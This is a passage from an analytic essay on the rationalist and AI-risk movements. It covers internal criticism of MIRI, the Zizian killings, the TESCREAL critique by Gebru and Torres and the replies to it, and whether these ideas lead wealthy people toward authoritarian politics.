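A moderator has the right to delete a post that frightens readers, but banning the subject for five years was a poor way to deal with a bad argument. Members could not openly explain to each other what was wrong with the argument, and outsiders assumed that the community secretly believed it. The ban also made the basilisk famous. The episode is evidence that one man could close a subject on his own judgement, and that the site had no regular way to overrule him. Members objected loudly for years, so they were far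 from completely deferential. We can infer very little from a moderator's control over a website about how he would want a country to be run.

### Criticism from inside

Some of the harshest criticism of the Singularity Institute appeared on the site its founder had created. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on Less Wrong. He advised people against donating to the institute. He thought it had overlooked safer designs, in which an AI would work as a tool rather than pursue its own goals, and he doubted that its staff had the skill or track record to justify their confidence.

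The reaction to Karnofsky's critical post was not typical of a group that punishes its critics. Readers voted the post up until it was among the most popular in the site's history. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, conceded that many of the complaints about its past competence were correct. Karnofsky later helped found Open Philanthropy, which became the institute's largest donor.

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI (as the institute was by then called), published a darker account of her time there on Less Wrong. She described a culture of secrecy in which colleagues discouraged each other from talking about dangerous ideas, and intense fear that the world would soon end, and connected both with a psychotic episode she had suffered in 2017. In the hundreds of comments that followed, some people from the same circles recognised what she described, while others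 disputed her facts or thought she had the causes wrong.

From 2018, MIRI had a formal policy of keeping most of its research private by default, because its leaders feared that publishing it would help others build dangerous AI. Even if the policy was justified, a researcher who cannot describe her work to outsiders has to rely on colleagues to judge whether it makes sense, which can make a group insular. Taylor's account is one person's testimony about a painful time, so it cannot show how common her experience was. She was able to publish it on the community's main forum, and people there argued about it in detail. This is evidence against the idea that the group suppressed dissent, though it does not make the experience she described less serious.

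### The Zizians

The Zizians, as outsiders called them, were the most extreme group to come out of the rationalist community and among its bitterest enemies. Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI risk, gathered a few followers there in the late 2010s. The group believed that killing animals for food was comparable to mass murder, and that the two halves of a person's brain could be separate selves with different moral characters. They also concluded from the rationalists' discussions of decision theory that one must never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences.

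LaSota and three others were arrested in November 2019 after they blocked the entrance to a retreat held by alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills and was close to MIRI. The four accused both organisations of covering up abuse and betraying their own principles.

News reports have since connected the group with six deaths between November 2022 and January 2025. The dead were a landlord in Vallejo, California, an associate's parents in Pennsylvania, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two of the group's associates. The landlord had shot one of those two during an earlier attack on him.

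Rationalists had published warnings about LaSota's circle, the Zizians, before the killings of January 2025. Afterwards they condemned the violence and discussed what had made some of their acquaintances vulnerable to it. A community that rewards people for following strange arguments to the end will sometimes attract someone who does so without the usual restraint, but the Zizians' isolation probably mattered more. They lived together, cut off friends who disagreed, and treated the larger community as corrupt, so the people best able to point out errors in their reasoning could no longer reach them.

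Hughes considered this risk in 2012. He was puzzled that people who believed AI would probably destroy humanity did little more to prevent it than donate a few dollars. He thought this was because the men attracted to these ideas had not grown up with guns and rarely lived near like-minded comrades with whom they could plan "direct action". He expected the violence to come from the movement's enemies. In 2011, a loose alliance of anarchists that had claimed responsibility for attacks on scientists listed the Singularity Institute among dozens of targets.

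The Zizians did have weapons and lived near each other, so his explanation looks shrewd. But none of the people killed was an AI researcher, and the group was not carrying out a plan to stop AI or acting on behalf of Yudkowsky or a future machine. The case is strong evidence that a small, closed group with a dominant personality can become dangerous, but it provides almost no evidence about whether wanting a friendly superintelligence leads to authoritarian politics.

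Yudkowsky and Soares have told their supporters not to use violence against AI companies or researchers, saying that it is wrong and would ruin any chance of a treaty. They accept that states might bomb a forbidden data centre. Most people who want laws similarly expect the police to enforce them and do not want their neighbours to try, though critics sometimes see the two positions as contradictory. The distinction between state and private force holds only if somebody can hold those states to account for how they use it.

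## TESCREAL: the charge extended to a family of movements

The critics of the 2000s mainly targeted one institute and its supporters. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a similar accusation against seven movements, including effective altruism, which is best known for raising money for malaria charities. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models and later founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to the groups they now criticise. In an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled becoming a transhumanist in the 2000s partly because the technology seemed inevitable and the best anyone could do was help steer it.

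### The seven movements

Torres formed the acronym TESCREAL from the movements' initials, roughly in the order in which they appeared.

| Movement | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; the organised movement dates from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit if people and markets are free | Max More's circle, 1988 |
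| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon surpass people, who should prepare for it | The 1990s |
| Cosmism | People will merge with technology, spread through space and redesign the universe | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Less Wrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can | The Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
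| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Oxford philosophers, the 2010s |

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have spread until nobody can see the boundaries between them. The article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to more than one". A person who donates through effective altruism and reads Less Wrong fits the second definition but may reject most of the seven ideologies. Evidence that people moved in the same circles therefore can't establish that they wanted the same future.

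### The argument of the 2024 paper

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it at length. Its main steps are:

1. The seven movements grew out of one another and share founders, members and funders.
2. Through transhumanism they descend from eugenics, and they have kept some of its attitudes to race, disability and intelligence.
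3. They look forward to a utopia, which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring about unless it destroyed humanity first.
4. Their supporters use the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction to justify building AGI, and to avoid responsibility for the harm that AI already does.

Gebru and Torres concluded that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, but accepted that many people working on AGI do not hold them.

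### Shared people and money

Gebru and Torres have good evidence that the movements share leaders. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of the Extropians' circle. Bostrom went on to direct an Oxford institute that became a centre of longtermism, and Yudkowsky started the rationalist community. Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote the cosmists' manifesto. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had spoken at the Singularity Summit.

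DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when hardly anyone could expect to make money soon from general-purpose AI, so belief in superintelligence helps explain why these companies exist. It does much less to explain why Microsoft and Google later spent billions, and Torres told Sirius that the profit motive was one of two causes of the AI race.

The overlap among leaders is a poor guide to ordinary members. Gebru and Torres studied primary texts, investigative reporting and histories, but did not survey the membership. Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a defence of the acronym, invents a guest at a Silicon Valley party who expects an intelligence explosion, a utopia on Earth and the colonisation of the universe. The example shows that one person could believe all this, but not how many people do. Sirius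 doubted that most people in the industry's boardrooms cared about trillions of future people. Torres agreed that many would not even use the word "transhumanism", but suspected that they held similar views.

Other writers have made stronger claims about the money. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris calls the public discussion of AI and existential risk "substantially Peter Thiel-funded". The claim is wrong about MIRI, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy.

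### Descent from eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton, who wrote after Darwin, and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters encouraged more births among people they considered fit and tried to prevent others from having children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to change people within a single generation. Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, connects the two waves.

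Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survive. A guide to their paper by Globaia, an educational group, lists some of their evidence. An influential 2002 paper by Bostrom includes among the existential risks "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent ones. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that deducted points for an IQ below 120 and gave less credit for work on poverty or climate change than for work on AI. In 1996 Bostrom, then a student, claimed on the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message, but did not say that the claim about intelligence was false.

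These episodes are serious evidence about how some influential people ranked others. Huxley's role adds little to that evidence. He also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund while he was president of the Eugenics Society, and that does not make wildlife conservation a form of eugenics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same method against the critics by tracing their language to early and mid-twentieth-century Christian theology. Even if that history is right, it does not show that the critics are wrong about AI.

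Whether eugenics implies authoritarian politics also depends on who makes the choice. The first eugenicists used the state to force people, whereas most transhumanists want patients and parents to decide for themselves. Parents may still feel they have to enhance their children if everyone else does. Torres told Sirius that altering embryos to prevent horrific diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, but worried about who would define an improvement. Unlike the libertarians, Hughes has a partial answer to this worry, because he wants public regulation of enhancement.

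### Utopia and extinction

Torres thinks the promised future is dangerous because of its size. Bostrom assumed a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, many of them digital. An action that lowered the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would then save, on average, 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. Anyone who took this calculation literally could use it to justify killing billions of people today for a tiny reduction in risk.

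Ozy Brennan, who writes from within effective altruism, gave the fullest reply to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan argued that philosophers treat such sums as paradoxes and look for ways to avoid the conclusion. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to its end "getting off the crazy train", though Brennan admitted that they find it hard to give a principled reason for stopping at one point rather than another. People who work on AI risk also tend to think that the danger is large and close, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years does not need 10⁵² future lives as a reason to prevent it.

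Gebru and Torres make an engineering argument that AGI is harmful. In their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they write that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods but cannot properly test an undefined one. Engineers know what to check on a bridge because it has to carry certain loads, but nobody can write a complete list of checks for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is a strong objection to any company's claim that an AGI is safe. Partial tests can still be useful, however, because evaluators can find out whether a general system can break into computer networks.

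They also argue that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves guardians of humanity while they exploit workers, use enormous amounts of energy and release unsafe products. People Torres would count as TESCREALists now make part of this complaint too, as the Center for AI Safety did in its 2026 statement against Anthropic.

### Hughes and Sennesh's reply

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, later a researcher at Vanderbilt University, responded in June 2023, before *First Monday* published the paper. Their essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", calls TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles, and defends a left-wing futurism of their own. They were still making the case in November 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what could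 replace it.

Left-wing futurism has a long history. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Alexander Thomas of the University of East London, a critic of transhumanism, acknowledges that the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal anticipated the movement's main concerns in the early twentieth century.

It is mostly wrong to call the accusation a "conspiracy theory", because Gebru and Torres rely largely on published books and known donations, and do not claim that the people building AGI are carrying out a secret plan. Torres came closer to such a claim in telling Sirius that longtermists try not to mention their real goals in public because they know how strange these sound. A better objection is that the theory is hard to refute, since Torres attributes both the desire to build AGI quickly and the desire to ban it to TESCREALism.

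Torres conceded to Sirius that transhumanists vary politically and described Hughes as a democratic socialist whose influence was minor compared with Bostrom's. Torres said the term TESCREAL was supposed to capture the movements' shared vision and "gesture at the worst aspects". A critic may reasonably study the worst aspects of a movement, especially if they have become the most influential. But aspects selected for being the worst aren't evidence of what the movement is generally like.

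Hughes's reply is consistent with his own warnings about Singularitarians. In his 2010 essay he attacked the idea that a wiser being should rule, but he also said that most transhumanists were liberal democrats. He could think one wing of the movement was dangerous and still object to condemning the whole movement.

Hughes's methods are harder to reconcile. He had explained Singularitarian beliefs partly by their religious ancestry, and in 2012 he blamed Thiel's money for helping the left's rivals to dominate the movement. That explanation resembles the one he later called conspiratorial. If he was right in 2012, Torres has good reason to concentrate on the dominant wing and treat Hughes as a minor figure. The board elections suggest that Hughes exaggerated in 2012, which supports his reply to Torres but makes his earlier history less reliable.

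### Becker on technological salvation

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, made a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He paid more attention than Gebru and Torres to whether the promised future is physically possible and to how the promises benefit the people who make them. Becker described an "ideology of technological salvation" among technology billionaires, whose believers treat every problem as one that technology can solve, profit from the solution, and hope to transcend death and all other limits.

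Becker objected that growth cannot continue for ever, even in space. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would increase roughly tenfold each century and exceed the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. This is a good answer to the Extropians' belief in boundless expansion, but it does not refute most plans for settling space or extending life, because they do not need growth on that scale.

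Effective altruists, whom Becker also criticised, deny that they sacrifice living people to an imagined future. Brennan had pointed out in reply to Torres that large funders such as Open Philanthropy support charities for people alive today as well as work on the far future, and that the two aims are often compatible. For example, a healthier and better-educated population is more likely to cope with later dangers.

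Becker did not think superintelligence was a realistic danger. In a September 2025 review in *The Atlantic*, he called those who warn of it the industry's useful idiots. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book he was reviewing, do not seem to be trying to promote the industry, since they want governments to stop its most ambitious work. Their warnings could still attract investors by making AI sound powerful. But Becker's objection assumes that the danger is imaginary, and rapid progress since then has made that much harder to believe. Torres faces the same problem, having told Sirius in 2023 that there was no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to real AGI.

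### Thomas on "up wing" politics

Thomas described these movements as an "up wing" instead of placing them on the left or the right. He took the idea from FM-2030, who argued in 1973 that the left and right were both "down" because they accepted the human predicament and only wanted to make life better within it. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later proposed up and down as the main political division of the future. In their version, up-wingers favour bold technological development, and down-wingers favour precaution and care for the environment.

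Thomas, following the scholar Dan Zimmer, traces both sides to cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves using information. Up-wingers learned from it to see life as information processing, and came to prize intelligence above everything else. Down-wingers learned to see life as a web of systems that depend on each other, and came to prize wisdom and restraint. Thomas belongs to the down wing. He argues that up-wing ideas now help technology billionaires to defend their power in three ways:

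- *Hierarchy.* In Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, he argues that people have to rank abilities before they can call a change an enhancement, and that such rankings can lead them to exclude others.
- *Exit.* Rockets, underground bunkers and tax avoidance let the rich imagine leaving behind the damage their businesses cause.
- *Scale.* Enormous numbers make present suffering look trivial. Thomas cites Bostrom's estimate that humanity loses 10²⁹ potential lives for every second it delays colonising our supercluster of galaxies.

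Some of the people Thomas criticises have answers. Max More rejects the word "utopia" because it suggests a finished, perfect state, and says that "extropia" means endless improvement. Thomas replies that More still imagines progress as one line of increasing knowledge and power. Bostrom argues for caution instead of haste in the 2003 essay that contains the huge estimate. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The essay therefore gives little justification to a company in a hurry, though Thomas's complaint about neglecting present suffering still applies to it.

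Thomas is more cautious than Torres about treating transhumanists as a single group. He calls transhumanism a "broad church" and distinguishes its libertarians from Hughes's technoprogressives. In his 2024 book, he also puts much of the blame on capitalism, which he thinks already treats people and nature as instruments. On this account, removing the ideology would not solve most of the problem.

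### Shared ancestry and shared politics

Members of the seven movements, or people with close links to them, want very different things done about AI. The table includes Torres for comparison.

| Person | Preferred policy | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes | Develop AI under public regulation | Elected governments |
| Goertzel | Build AGI gradually and openly | Developers at first, then humanity together |
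| Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who once called himself a TESCREAList | Build AI quickly, with little regulation | Companies and their customers |
| Yudkowsky | Halt work on superintelligence until people can make it safe | Governments bound by a treaty |
| Torres | A moratorium on AGI research, perhaps permanent | Democratic institutions |

On the most important practical question, whether to halt advanced AI development, Yudkowsky is closer to Torres than to Andreessen. Brennan criticised Torres for condemning Yudkowsky's treaty, which would permit military strikes, while supporting a moratorium that states might also have to enforce with the threat of force. Torres could answer that inspections and sanctions might be enough. But that would be a disagreement about how to enforce a ban, which people outside the seven movements also have about nuclear weapons.

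Shared ancestry is generally a poor guide to politics. The Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks came from the same Russian party and read the same books by Marx, but after 1917 the Bolsheviks built a one-party state and imprisoned many Mensheviks. In a more recent example, from fiction, Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, ask why right-wing libertarian billionaires love the left-wing novels of Iain M. Banks, which Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman all name among their favourites. If readers can enjoy Banks's imagined future without adopting his politics, they can also get an interest in superintelligence from Yudkowsky without adopting his politics.

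The acronym helps to predict which subjects someone takes seriously and argues about, but not whether that person will defend democracy. Brennan compared the people it covers to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. Torres seems to accept that their politics differ, writing in Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man* that the movement "supersedes the political spectrum".

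### Separating ideas from wealth and company interest

Many rich people fight regulation, buy influence and resent voters without ever thinking about the Singularity. To show that these ideas make such conduct worse, a critic would have to find cases in which wealth and company interest cannot explain it. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- Executives who hold the ideas evade public control more often than equally rich executives in oil, banking or retail who do not.
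- People turn against democratic limits after they adopt the ideas, and not after they become rich or a regulator threatens their company.
- Private documents show leaders overriding other people's consent because of the far future, when a more democratic choice would have earned them as much money or more.
- Believers with no fortune and no shares in an AI company support unaccountable rule more often than similar people who have never taken an interest in these ideas.

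Silicon Valley politics offers a rough version of the first comparison. In *Understanding TESCREAL*, Troy observed that employees of large technology companies had long donated mostly to Democrats, while prominent industry figures were joining right-leaning movements. If TESCREAL ideas are "the water that these people swim in", as Torres told Sirius, they cannot alone explain why some owners moved right when their staff did not. Wealth is a more obvious difference between the two groups, though owners may also believe the ideas more strongly.

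Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offers the best evidence that ideas influence behaviour. He supported effective altruism and went to prison for stealing billions of dollars from his customers. A former colleague testified that Bankman-Fried would accept a coin toss in which tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. If heads makes the world 2.1 times as good, each toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05 times the world's current value, so someone who maximises expected value should keep tossing. After ten tosses, the world has one chance in 1,024 of still existing. Someone who reasons this way will take risks with other people's lives that an ordinary swindler might refuse. But the fraud also made Bankman-Fried rich and famous, and other effective altruists who knew the same arguments condemned it.

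An FTX memo is harder to explain by profit. It discussed buying the island nation of Nauru so that effective altruists could survive a disaster that killed almost everyone else. Nobody bought the island, and the plan was to survive rather than to rule, but the memo suggests that the ideas could influence what rich people considered doing with a country that wasn't theirs.

Their ideas can also lead wealthy people to support more public control. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. A pause could have cost Tallinn money, because he has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.
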